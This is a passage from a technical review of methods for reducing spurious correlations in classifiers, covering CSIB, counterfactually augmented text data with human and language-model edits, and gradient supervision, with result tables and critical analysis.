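Removing x₂ would not have solved the problem either, because x₁ also contains the spurious feature. In training, x₁ is −5 or −3 for one class and 3 or 5 for the other, so a threshold at zero fits perfectly. In the test environment, x₁ is 0 or 4, and the same threshold labels both classes 1. Rescaling the inputs to make them uncorrelated, a common preprocessing step, would not make the invariant and spurious features perpendicular, because those features are correlated in the training data.

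A sound version of the test would change the spurious feature itself, for example by replacing a pasture with dunes while leaving the cow unchanged. But that requires knowing what the feature is, and CSIB was meant to work without that knowledge.

### Results on synthetic data

Deng and Jia tested CSIB on three synthetic problems, each with five invariant and five spurious dimensions. The problems differ in the entropy and margin of their features. A feature's margin is the distance from the best flat boundary to the nearest training example, and gradient descent tends to favour features with a large margin.

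| Problem | Relation between the features | Lower entropy | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Animal and background always match | Invariant | Spurious |
| Example 2 | Invariant = spurious + noise | Spurious | About equal |
| Example 3 | Spurious features depend on the label | Spurious | Invariant |

Each problem also has a scrambled version, marked S, in which a random unitary matrix mixes the features. A real unitary matrix is orthogonal, so none of the synthetic experiments tests the tilted case above.

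The next table gives test errors with one training environment. The last two columns show the results when Deng and Jia tried ten hyperparameter settings for each method instead of three. A reference predictor, the oracle, had an error of 0.00 on every problem.

| Problem | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB | IRM, ten settings | CSIB, ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
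| Example 1S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Example 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2S | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Example 3S | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Example 2 gives the best evidence that the counterfactual labels help. IB-ERM is CSIB without the labels and removals, and its error is 0.50, compared with 0.00 for CSIB. The comparison with IRM is less clear because, with ten settings, CSIB beats IRM only on the scrambled version, where its error is 0.00 and IRM's is 0.30.

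CSIB has a mean error of 0.10 on Example 2S, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Five runs would give those figures if four had no error and one had an error of 0.50. Deng and Jia attribute the failures to using variance instead of entropy during training.

Example 1 shows another effect of imperfect entropy minimization. CSIB stopped in the first round because the labels of the edited copies differed, so it has the same error as IB-ERM, 0.23. A predictor that used only the animal would have made almost no errors, so the features CSIB kept were almost certainly a mixture of animal and background.

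Variance can favour such mixtures even when entropy does not. Suppose that shape and background each equal 1 for a cow or −1 for a camel, plus independent noise of ±0.1. Shape alone has 2 bits of entropy and the average of shape and background has 2.5, so entropy favours shape. But averaging cancels some of the noise, which halves the variance within each class from 0.01 to 0.005, so variance favours the mixture.

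Example 1 is hard partly because animal and background match in every training example. When Deng and Jia introduced exceptions, ERM, IB-ERM and CSIB all reached an error of 0.00 with one environment. In a second set of runs, IB-ERM again reached 0.00 but ERM stayed at 0.50, so exceptions alone do not ensure that ERM succeeds.

On Example 3S, IRM beats CSIB by 0.09 to 0.21 with three hyperparameter settings, but CSIB beats IRM by 0.01 to 0.04 with ten. ERM does fairly well on both versions of Example 3 because the invariant features have the larger margin. IB-ERM does much worse than ERM because it selects the low-entropy spurious features. The bottleneck can therefore make a classifier worse unless the selected features are checked.

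Adding environments did not reliably reduce CSIB's error. On Example 2S, the error was 0.10 with one or three environments and 0.20 with six. On Example 3S, it was 0.21 with one, 0.01 with three and 0.11 with six.

All these figures depend on some information about the test environment. In the public code, which szubing posted as *CSIB*, the commands for collecting results choose hyperparameters using 20 labelled test examples. If a predictor's true error is 0.50, its error on 20 examples has a standard error of about 0.11. Twenty examples are therefore enough to distinguish a predictor that uses only the background from one that makes no mistakes, and choosing hyperparameters this way helps every method that has them to tune. Someone preparing a classifier for an unknown environment would not have those examples. The code has an option to choose hyperparameters from training data alone,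 but the commands given for the published comparison do not use it.

### Coloured digits

Deng and Jia first submitted a version with only synthetic experiments, and a reviewer asked for at least one with realistic data. The published paper adds an experiment on a coloured version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Deng and Jia flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured each digit to match its label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Each environment has 10,000 images.

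| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 9.94% |
| IB-ERM | 9.94% |
| IRM | 20.39% |
| IB-IRM | 43.84% |
| CSIB | 60.03% |
| Oracle | 84.72% |

A classifier that used only colour would score about 10%, so ERM and IB-ERM apparently learned little besides colour. IB-ERM's result is expected from the entropy argument. As *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) points out, colour has less entropy than digit shape in this dataset, so a bottleneck alone may favour it. CSIB was the only method to beat random guessing.

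The oracle is a misleading target for CSIB. It was trained and tested in the same environment, so it could use colour, which predicts the label there with 90% accuracy once a classifier learns the reversal. A classifier that used only shape could not exceed 75%, because a quarter of the labels do not match the digit. The oracle reached 84.72%, so it must have used colour.

CSIB's accuracy of 60% is well below even the 75% ceiling. A classifier that ignores colour and identifies the digit's group correctly with probability a has an accuracy of 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a). If CSIB ignored colour, then a = 0.70, which is poor for such an easy recognition task. Alternatively, CSIB may have recognised the shapes better than this but still given some weight to colour. Separate accuracies for images whose colour matched the label and images whose colour did not would help to distinguish the two explanations,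 but Deng and Jia report only the overall figure.

### Labelling the edited inputs

Deng and Jia do not say who or what labelled the counterfactual digits, and the instructions with the public code do not cover coloured MNIST. For the synthetic problems, the formula that generated the data can provide the label of any edited input. Digits have no such formula, so someone would have to look at the edited image or write a rule that relies on knowing which feature changed. The MNIST result is therefore weak evidence that CSIB works with human labels.

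A large M makes human labelling harder. In the linear model every input has a label, however extreme its values, but a photograph with a pixel direction set to a very large number may look like noise, and a person may be unable to say whether it shows a cow or a camel. A smaller M would keep the image recognizable but might not change the label even when the used directions contain invariant features, and the algorithm would then wrongly remove those features.

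The algorithm is also sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a person mislabels each copy independently with probability e, the comparison of their labels is wrong with probability 2e(1 − e), or 9.5% when e is 5%. The algorithm stops with a spurious predictor if the labels wrongly differ, and removes invariant features, with no step to restore them, if the labels wrongly agree. Asking about several training examples each round and taking the majority answer would reduce this risk, but the published algorithm uses only one.

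The guarantee covers only linear features and linear classifiers, as Deng and Jia acknowledge. For other data, they suggest first learning a representation that mixes the causal and spurious features linearly, then running CSIB on that representation. By the argument above, the two kinds of feature would also have to be perpendicular.

If several directions encode the background, CSIB may need a round for each, because removing one leaves the others. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that projecting out one direction of a large pretrained network's features works much worse than training on counterfactuals, because the network spreads each concept over redundant directions.

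### Related methods since

No one seems to have independently reproduced CSIB or directly extended it to neural networks. Some later methods share parts of CSIB's design. In *Counterfactual-Enhanced Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Chang, Yang and colleagues also combine counterfactuals with an information bottleneck, but they use neural networks to judge the opinion a text expresses about one aspect of a product or service.

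*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) also works with one training environment and starts from the features a first predictor learns. It assumes that ordinary training has found the spurious feature, then draws a subsample of the training data in which that feature is balanced and trains a new predictor on it. This avoids the need to label unnatural inputs. But the method doesn't check its assumption, and if the first predictor has learned the invariant feature, balancing will remove the wrong information. The method also can't work when the spurious feature always matches the label, because no subsample can balance it.

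## Human-edited text: reviews and sentence pairs with flipped labels

In CSIB, a person labels inputs that an algorithm has pushed to extreme values, and these inputs may be unreadable. With text, a person can instead be given a label and write an input to fit it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit texts until a different label applied. They then trained classifiers on the original and edited texts together, a combination known as counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

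They worked on two tasks. In the first, a classifier labels film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. In the second, natural language inference, it labels pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction (the premise rules it out) or neutral (neither). The sentence pairs came from SNLI, which contains about 570,000 pairs based on photo captions.

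### What the editors did

Under the instructions for reviews, editors had to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. One editor turned a negative review positive by changing "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raising the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic" to make a review negative.

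For each sentence pair, workers wrote two new hypotheses for the original premise and two new premises for the original hypothesis, one for each of the other labels. For example, with the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", changing the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field" turned entailment into contradiction.

| Training examples | Original | Edited | Combined |
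|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,707 | 1,707 | 3,414 |
| Sentence pairs | 1,666 | 6,664 | 8,330 |

The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. Other workers checked the sentence pairs, and about 9% of that data was discarded. In pilot studies, an edit took four or five minutes. The whole collection cost $10,778.

These edits all change the label, but they also weaken spurious features. Someone who rewrites a negative review of a horror film to make it positive usually keeps the word "horror", so the word appears in both the negative original and the positive edit. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Neither word predicted the label in the combined set of original and edited reviews.

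### Results on reviews

The table gives accuracy on original and edited test reviews for a linear classifier based on word frequencies and for BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
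| 3,414 combined | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,414 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original + 1,707 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the two training sets of 3,414 reviews. Replacing half the originals with edits lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9 points on edited ones. When Kaushik and colleagues instead added the edits to 19,000 originals, BERT's accuracy on original reviews did not fall.

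High accuracy on edited reviews may partly reflect the editors' habits, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Text from other sources is a better test. Training BERT on the combined data instead of the same number of originals raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of classifier and these three sources, the combined data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

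### Results on sentence pairs

A known flaw in SNLI is that the hypothesis alone can reveal the label, because the workers who wrote the dataset often produced contradictions by adding words such as "nobody". A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can label 69% of the pairs correctly, compared with 35% for always giving the most common label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the combined data scored 44%.

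With both sentences available, BERT had the following accuracies.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,330 combined | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,330 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The edits helped most on edited premises, where each hypothesis appears with two different labels. But Kaushik and colleagues did not test these classifiers on sentence pairs from other sources.

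Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the combined set of about 8,300 pairs, on equally large samples of unedited SNLI, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. They tested the models on MNLI, which uses the same task with text from ten sources. Models trained on the combined set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the equally large unedited samples.

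The gain over the 1,700 originals may therefore come from having more text of any kind. Minimal edits also add less variety than new examples. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the combined data and 60,200 in an unedited sample of the same size. They saw no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, report a similar comparison on MNLI. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. RoBERTa had more pretraining, so it may already have learned what the edits teach.

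Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, found that BERT and RoBERTa generally did better when trained on CAD than on the same amount of original data, even for sentence pairs. Training choices may explain why this conflicts with the results of Huang and colleagues, who searched over learning rates and batch sizes and used a validation set to decide when to stop training. Fan and colleagues used fixed settings and chose among saved models by their performance on the training set.

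### Why editing one feature can hide another

Joshi and He explain the mixed results with a linear model. Each label y is +1 or −1, and each feature is y times a constant, plus Gaussian noise. Least squares then gives the classifier the weights

w = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[xy],

where x is the vector of features and E is an average over the training data.

Take two features, u and v, each equal to y plus independent noise of variance 1. Then E[u²] and E[v²] are 2, while E[uv], E[uy] and E[vy] are all 1. The weights must satisfy

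2w_u + w_v = 1 and w_u + 2w_v = 1,

so both are ⅓.

Now suppose editors change only u. The most effective edit shifts u by −2y, which moves its average to that of the opposite class. A positive example with u = 1.4 and v = 0.6 becomes negative, with u = −0.6 and v unchanged. In the combined data, each value of v occurs once with each label, so E[vy] and E[uv] fall to zero. The equations become 2w_u = 1 and 2w_v = 0, so the weight is ½ on u and zero on v.

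This calculation is the same whether v is spurious or invariant, but the effect on accuracy in a new environment is not.

| Feature v in the new environment | Accuracy without edits | Accuracy with edits to u |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious, with its relation to the label reversed | 50% | 84% |
| Invariant | 92% | 84% |

Editors can therefore remove a spurious feature from the classifier without knowing what it is, by leaving it unchanged in the text. But this also removes any invariant feature they don't edit. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "the two children are eating". An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the classifier learns to ignore the number.

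With a spurious feature also present, partial edits can be worse than none. Let the invariant features have a total squared strength of 1, of which editors change a share a, and let the spurious features also have a strength of 1. Joshi and He measure the mean squared difference from the score of an ideal classifier, in an environment where the spurious features are pure noise. This error is 1/6 without edits and

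(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

with them. If a is 0.2, the edits double the error to ⅓. If a is 0.8, they cut it to about 0.06. Edits do harm whenever a is below ½. The paper puts this threshold at 0.767, but its proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited invariant features, which both depend on the label. In an environment where the spurious relation reverses, the threshold is only ⅛.

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) may suit sentiment classification better than natural language inference. A review usually expresses its opinion many times, so an editor has to change several invariant features to flip its label, while changing one word is often enough to flip the label of a sentence pair.

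### Testing one type of edit at a time

Joshi and He sorted the human-edited sentence pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edited pairs of a single type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show accuracy on test pairs that differ by each type of edit.

| Edits in training | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
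|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase changes | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on word swaps or insertions helped with the same type of edit and mostly hurt with others, as the linear model predicts. But the harm from word swaps disappeared when Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different samples of the data. Training on word swaps then beat training on unedited data on all six types of edit. Training on insertions still hurt, and scored 58% on negation compared with 67% for unedited data.

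The harm also depends on the proportion of edits. When edits made up 10% of a larger training set of 7,000 pairs, no type of edit lowered any test score by more than 1.5 points. The unedited pairs presumably kept the neglected features useful.

With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. But collecting more human edits did not add variety fast enough, and CAD gave higher MNLI accuracy than unedited data only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. In larger sets, its accuracy was lower.

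### When edits strengthen a spurious correlation

Editors sometimes flip the label by changing the spurious feature, which the linear model assumes they leave unchanged. For example, the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to insert "not", and negation was already a spurious sign of contradiction in SNLI.

Suppose that a dataset has 100 entailments, 2 of them with a negation word in the hypothesis, and 100 contradictions, 10 of them with one. Of the 12 examples with negation, 10 are contradictions, or 83%. Editors then rewrite each entailment as a contradiction and each contradiction as an entailment. Of the new examples, 40 contradictions and 2 entailments contain "not". When the original and edited examples are combined, 50 of the 54 with negation are contradictions, or 93%. Editing has therefore strengthened the correlation between negation and contradiction, and increased the number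 of training examples that show it from 12 to 54.

Joshi and He found this pattern in the human edits. Contradictions made up a larger share of pairs with negation in CAD than in the original data. They then tested RoBERTa on MNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited pairs and 55.7% after training on CAD. Huang and colleagues had also found that CAD did worse on negation, in a test that added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the end of MNLI hypotheses.

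Edited premises should not cause this problem, because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes. The likely source is the edited hypotheses.

### More varied edits

One response is to make the edits more diverse. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) used a search system and the language model GPT-3 instead of human editors. They trained the search system on human-edited pairs to find text with the opposite label rather than the same meaning. For each review, it searched about 8 million sentences from other reviews. GPT-3 then rewrote the original review using words from the search results, following the instructions Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers.

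Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 edits to the full IMDb training set and trained DeBERTa, another pretrained language model.

| Added to the training set | Tweets | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3 edits without search | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
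| CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% |

CORE did better than human edits on all three outside sources, even though 41% of its edited reviews had the wrong label in a sample the researchers checked. With so many errors, the flipped labels may not be the main reason for the gain. Exposure to other kinds of text could also help. The search collection included Yelp reviews, so the Yelp test was not entirely new. Adding the retrieved text without rewriting it raised accuracy on film-review sentences to 88.3%.

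The results on sentence pairs are better evidence that varied edits help. GPT-3 without search used negation in 1,400 edits, compared with 691 for CORE. On HANS, a test that penalizes classifiers for assuming that shared words mean entailment, the GPT-3 edits lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 64.4%, while CORE raised it to 72.6%. CORE made little difference on several other inference tests.

### Changing the training objective

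Fan and colleagues kept the human edits and changed the loss. They call the neglect of unedited invariant features "myopia", and note that original and edited data have complementary faults. Suppose that training on the originals gives weights of (1, 1, 1) to an edited invariant feature, an unedited invariant feature and a spurious feature. The ideal weights are (1, 1, 0), and CAD gives (1, 0, 0). Averaging the original and CAD weights gives (1, ½, ½), which is closer in direction to the ideal than either, with a cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the originals and 0.71 for CAD.

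Their training objective is

L = L_P + αL_IRM + βL_OCD,

where L_P is the ordinary prediction loss and α and β set the strength of two penalties. L_IRM is the gradient penalty from invariant risk minimization, with the original texts as one environment and the edited texts as another. L_OCD compares the representations of an original and its edited version. It ignores the part of each representation that determines the prediction and penalizes the squared distance between the remaining parts, which should be the same if the editor changed nothing else.

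| Average accuracy on outside data | CAD | CAD with both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, reviews | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| RoBERTa, reviews | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| BERT, sentence pairs | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 71.0% | 72.7% |

The gains from the invariance penalty are consistent but small, and the explanation for them is doubtful. In the linear model, an unedited feature predicts y in the original texts and −y in the edited ones. Because its relation to the label reverses between the two environments, the penalty should discourage its use even if the feature is invariant.

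The quality of the edits mattered more than the objective. With two earlier sets of edits made by automatic word substitution, the penalties raised RoBERTa's average on reviews from 81.6% to 87.5% and from 83.8% to 88.8%, both below the 90.3% from training on the unedited originals alone.

Other methods also change the training objective. *PairCFR* (2024) adds contrastive learning, which adjusts the distances between representations according to their labels, and gradient supervision trains on the difference between paired examples.

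### Edits by newer language models

The experiments up to 2023 used classifiers that are now old, and GPT-3 edits text poorly by current standards. Newer language models can edit text cheaply, but recent tests still show a gap between reviews and sentence pairs.

In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a language model revise each edit until a classifier's prediction changed, giving the model feedback after every failed attempt. They then trained classifiers on edits by OLMo2-7B, a small open model. In each column, the table shows the best score among six kinds of feedback.

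| Training data | Original reviews | Human-edited reviews | Original sentence pairs | Human-edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9% | 50.1% | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| With human edits | 92.7% | 91.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| With OLMo2 edits | 93.1% | 90.9% | 44.1% | 36.9% |

OLMo2's edits nearly matched human edits on reviews but added little on sentence pairs. The large gains on reviews warrant some caution because the classifier trained without edits was much weaker than the BERT of Kaushik and colleagues, and the comparison did not include an equal number of extra unedited reviews.

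The stopping rule is also risky for removing spurious features because it depends on the classifier's prediction, not the true label. If a classifier relies on genre, changing "horror" to "romantic" could change its prediction without changing the reviewer's opinion. Training on that edit with the new label would strengthen the classifier's reliance on genre.

Larger open models have trouble with sentence pairs too. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B to edit English texts so that a classifier's prediction would change. The models succeeded 87% to 92% of the time on topic classification, but only 43% to 51% of the time on inference. In some of those failures, the edit may have been correct and the classifier wrong. In *Macro* (2026), edits that Gemma3-12B wrote from simple prompts lowered accuracy on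 two topic datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a version trained to write better counterfactuals raised it on both.

Choosing which spurious patterns to target before editing has given better results on natural language inference. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first counted which two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses best predict each label. "Nobody is", for example, always indicated contradiction. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premises, but not the hypotheses, of pairs containing these phrases, so that each phrase occurred equally often with two conflicting labels. Román Jaimes kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model, rather than phrase counts, to propose the patterns to target.

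The classifier was ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained model already fine-tuned on all of SNLI. Román Jaimes measured how often it labelled both the original and the edited version of a pair correctly.

| Further training | Original SNLI accuracy | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Edits and their originals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an equal number of random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

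Mixing in a new random sample of ordinary pairs on each pass through the data recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain. Since the classifier had already seen all of SNLI, extra data alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But the same language models wrote and checked the edited test pairs, and the classifier wasn't tested on MNLI or any other outside source, where human edits had failed to beat ordinary data.

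Other methods do not use minimal edits that flip the label. *CoBA* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite texts to counter several biases at once, and work on clinical notes rewrites a known confounder while keeping the label the same.

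## Gradient supervision: training on the difference between paired examples

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixed set of original texts and human-edited versions. Ordinary training adds up a separate loss for each example, so it does not use the pairing between each edit and its original. Yet the difference between the two versions shows which change to the input changes the label. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) added a loss that uses this difference.

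### The loss

The gradient of a classifier's output f with respect to its input x, written ∇f(x), is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. Let x₀ be an example with label 0 and x₁ its counterfactual with label 1. The output should rise from x₀ to x₁, so the gradient at each of them should point along d = x₁ − x₀. The gradient supervision loss is

L_GS = 1 − (∇f(x) · d) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖d‖).

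The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. The paper defines d as the partner minus the current example, which has the right sign at x₀ but needs reversing at x₁. With several classes, the loss applies to the gradient of the correct class's score.

The full objective is

L = L_main + λL_GS,

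where L_main is the ordinary prediction loss and λ sets the weight of the new one. Teney and colleagues justify it with the approximation

f(x₁) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀) · (x₁ − x₀),

which is accurate when the two examples are close. For a gradient of a given length, the outputs then differ most when the gradient points from one example to the other. Training on a gradient requires second derivatives, which cost two extra backward passes through the network for each batch.

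### Rotating a spurious boundary

As before, let s be the animal's shape (+1 for a cow) and b the background (+1 for grass). The training set has cows on grass, camels on sand, and a photograph of a cow on grass edited to replace the cow with a camel. Suppose a classifier outputs "cow" when s + 3b − 3 is positive.

| Photograph | (s, b) | In training | s + 3b − 3 | s alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
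| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Camel on grass | (−1, 1) | yes, edited | −1 | −1 |
| Camel on sand | (−1, −1) | yes | −7 | −1 |
| Cow on sand | (1, −1) | no | −5 | 1 |

The classifier gives the background three times the weight of the shape. It still labels every training photograph correctly, including both members of the pair, but it mislabels the cow on sand.

The difference between the paired photographs is d = (2, 0), and the gradient is (1, 3) everywhere. Their cosine is 2/(2√10) = 0.32, so the gradient loss is 0.68. This loss falls as the gradient turns towards (1, 0) and reaches zero when the background has no weight. The boundary between "cow" and "camel" turns with the gradient until it separates the animals on either background. The ordinary loss corrects the constant −3, which would otherwise make the classifier label every photograph "camel".

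With gradient supervision, one pair is enough to determine α in the earlier score (1 − α)s + αb, because the gradient loss is zero only at α = 0. By contrast, a single counterfactual label left every α below ½ possible.

With a linear classifier and many pairs, the average gradient loss is lowest when the weights are proportional to the sum of the difference vectors, each scaled to length 1. Changes that vary at random from pair to pair tend to cancel in this sum, so the classifier gives weight mainly to changes that recur.

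### Where the pairs come from

Teney and colleagues tested the loss on four tasks, taking the gradient with respect to a vector of features rather than pixels or words. For text, they specify only the output of the text encoder, which in these models would be the vectors listed here.

| Task | Source of the pairs | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering | Mask the image regions that people looked at to answer, and mark no answer as correct | Features of up to 36 image regions |
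| Multi-label images | Erase an object from a photograph, and delete its label | 2,048 features, averaged over the image |
| Sentiment analysis | Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews | Average of the word vectors, 50 numbers |
| Natural language inference | Kaushik and colleagues' edited sentence pairs | One vector per sentence, 100 numbers in all |

The photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. A generative network had already erased objects from many of them and filled the gaps. For example, it might remove the surfboard from a photograph of a surfer. For visual question answering, only about 7% of the training questions had the necessary record of where people looked.

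The image features come from a fixed pretrained network, so the loss can stop the classifier from using the background but cannot remove it from the features. The text models learned more of their own features but were very simple. They averaged word vectors, ignoring word order, and trimmed each text to 32 tokens (words or punctuation marks). If an editor changed only words outside those 32, the model received identical inputs with different labels.

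### Results on photographs and text

The table compares training on the originals alone, on the originals and edits together, and on the same combined data with the gradient loss. The last column shows results for the gradient loss with random pairs instead of true ones. The COCO figures are mean average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that do not. The other figures are accuracies.

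| Test data | Originals | With edits | With edits and loss | Loss on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 71.8% | 72.1% | 72.9% | 71.8% |
| COCO, edited | 58.1% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 63.9% |
| COCO, edited, new combinations of objects | 54.8% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| Film reviews, original | 82.6% | 82.0% | 83.8% | 49.2% |
| Film reviews, edited | 55.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 52.0% |
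| Amazon reviews | 78.6% | 80.8% | 81.6% | 47.4% |
| Twitter posts | 61.0% | 63.1% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 82.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% | 57.4% |
| SNLI, original | 42.0% | 39.1% | 44.4% | 40.4% |
| SNLI, edited | 59.0% | 57.8% | 61.2% | 58.6% |
| MNLI | 46.0% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 45.7% |

With true pairs, adding the loss raised accuracy in every row, by 0.8 to 5.3 points over training on the same data without it. Some of the gains on outside reviews may be due to chance. Each of those tests used 2,000 texts, so an accuracy near 81% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is larger than the 0.8-point gain on Amazon reviews.

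The random pairs are most informative on COCO, where they made almost no difference, so the benefit there must depend on using the right pairs. On reviews, they reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing on three of the five tests, but this is a weak control because the best weight λ for reviews was 20, and such a heavy penalty in meaningless directions would ruin most classifiers. Random pairs with opposite labels would have been a fairer comparison, since they would test whether the two texts need to be versions of each other. The random pairs probably did not have opposite labels, because their differences would then still have pointed, on average, from negative reviews to positive ones.

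For sentence pairs, λ was only 0.01, and random pairs raised MNLI accuracy from 42.4% to 45.7%, three quarters of the gain from true pairs. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than information about which changes matter, perhaps a general regularizing effect. The classifiers were also weak. Their best accuracy on original SNLI pairs was 44.4%, compared with 73.5% for the BERT model of Kaushik and colleagues, which used the same training data.

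### Results on visual question answering

In this task, a model receives an image and a question and chooses among about 2,000 answers. In the test, VQA-CP, the first words of a question relate to its answer differently than in the training data. Teney and colleagues also made a "focused" version that keeps only the image regions people looked at, which should make the questions easier for a model that uses the right evidence.

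| Test | Training | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | With edits | 61.3% | 15.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Standard | With edits and loss | 64.5% | 15.3% | 45.9% | 46.8% |
| Focused | With edits | 57.3% | 9.2% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Focused | With edits and loss | 63.5% | 10.5% | 41.4% | 46.2% |

On the standard test, the whole gain comes from yes/no questions. Teney and colleagues warn that these scores are unreliable, because a model that always gives the same answer can score above 62%, so they also trained a simpler model on "other" questions alone. Adding the loss lowered its accuracy from 45.0% to 44.7% on the standard test and from 40.6% to 38.3% on the focused one. They did not try random pairs on this task, so the results here are little evidence that the loss helps.

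Later progress on the benchmark has the same weakness. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) lists CF-VQA at 53.55% overall. CF-VQA scored 91.15% on yes/no questions but only 44.97% on "other" questions, slightly below the model with gradient supervision.

### What the loss leaves open

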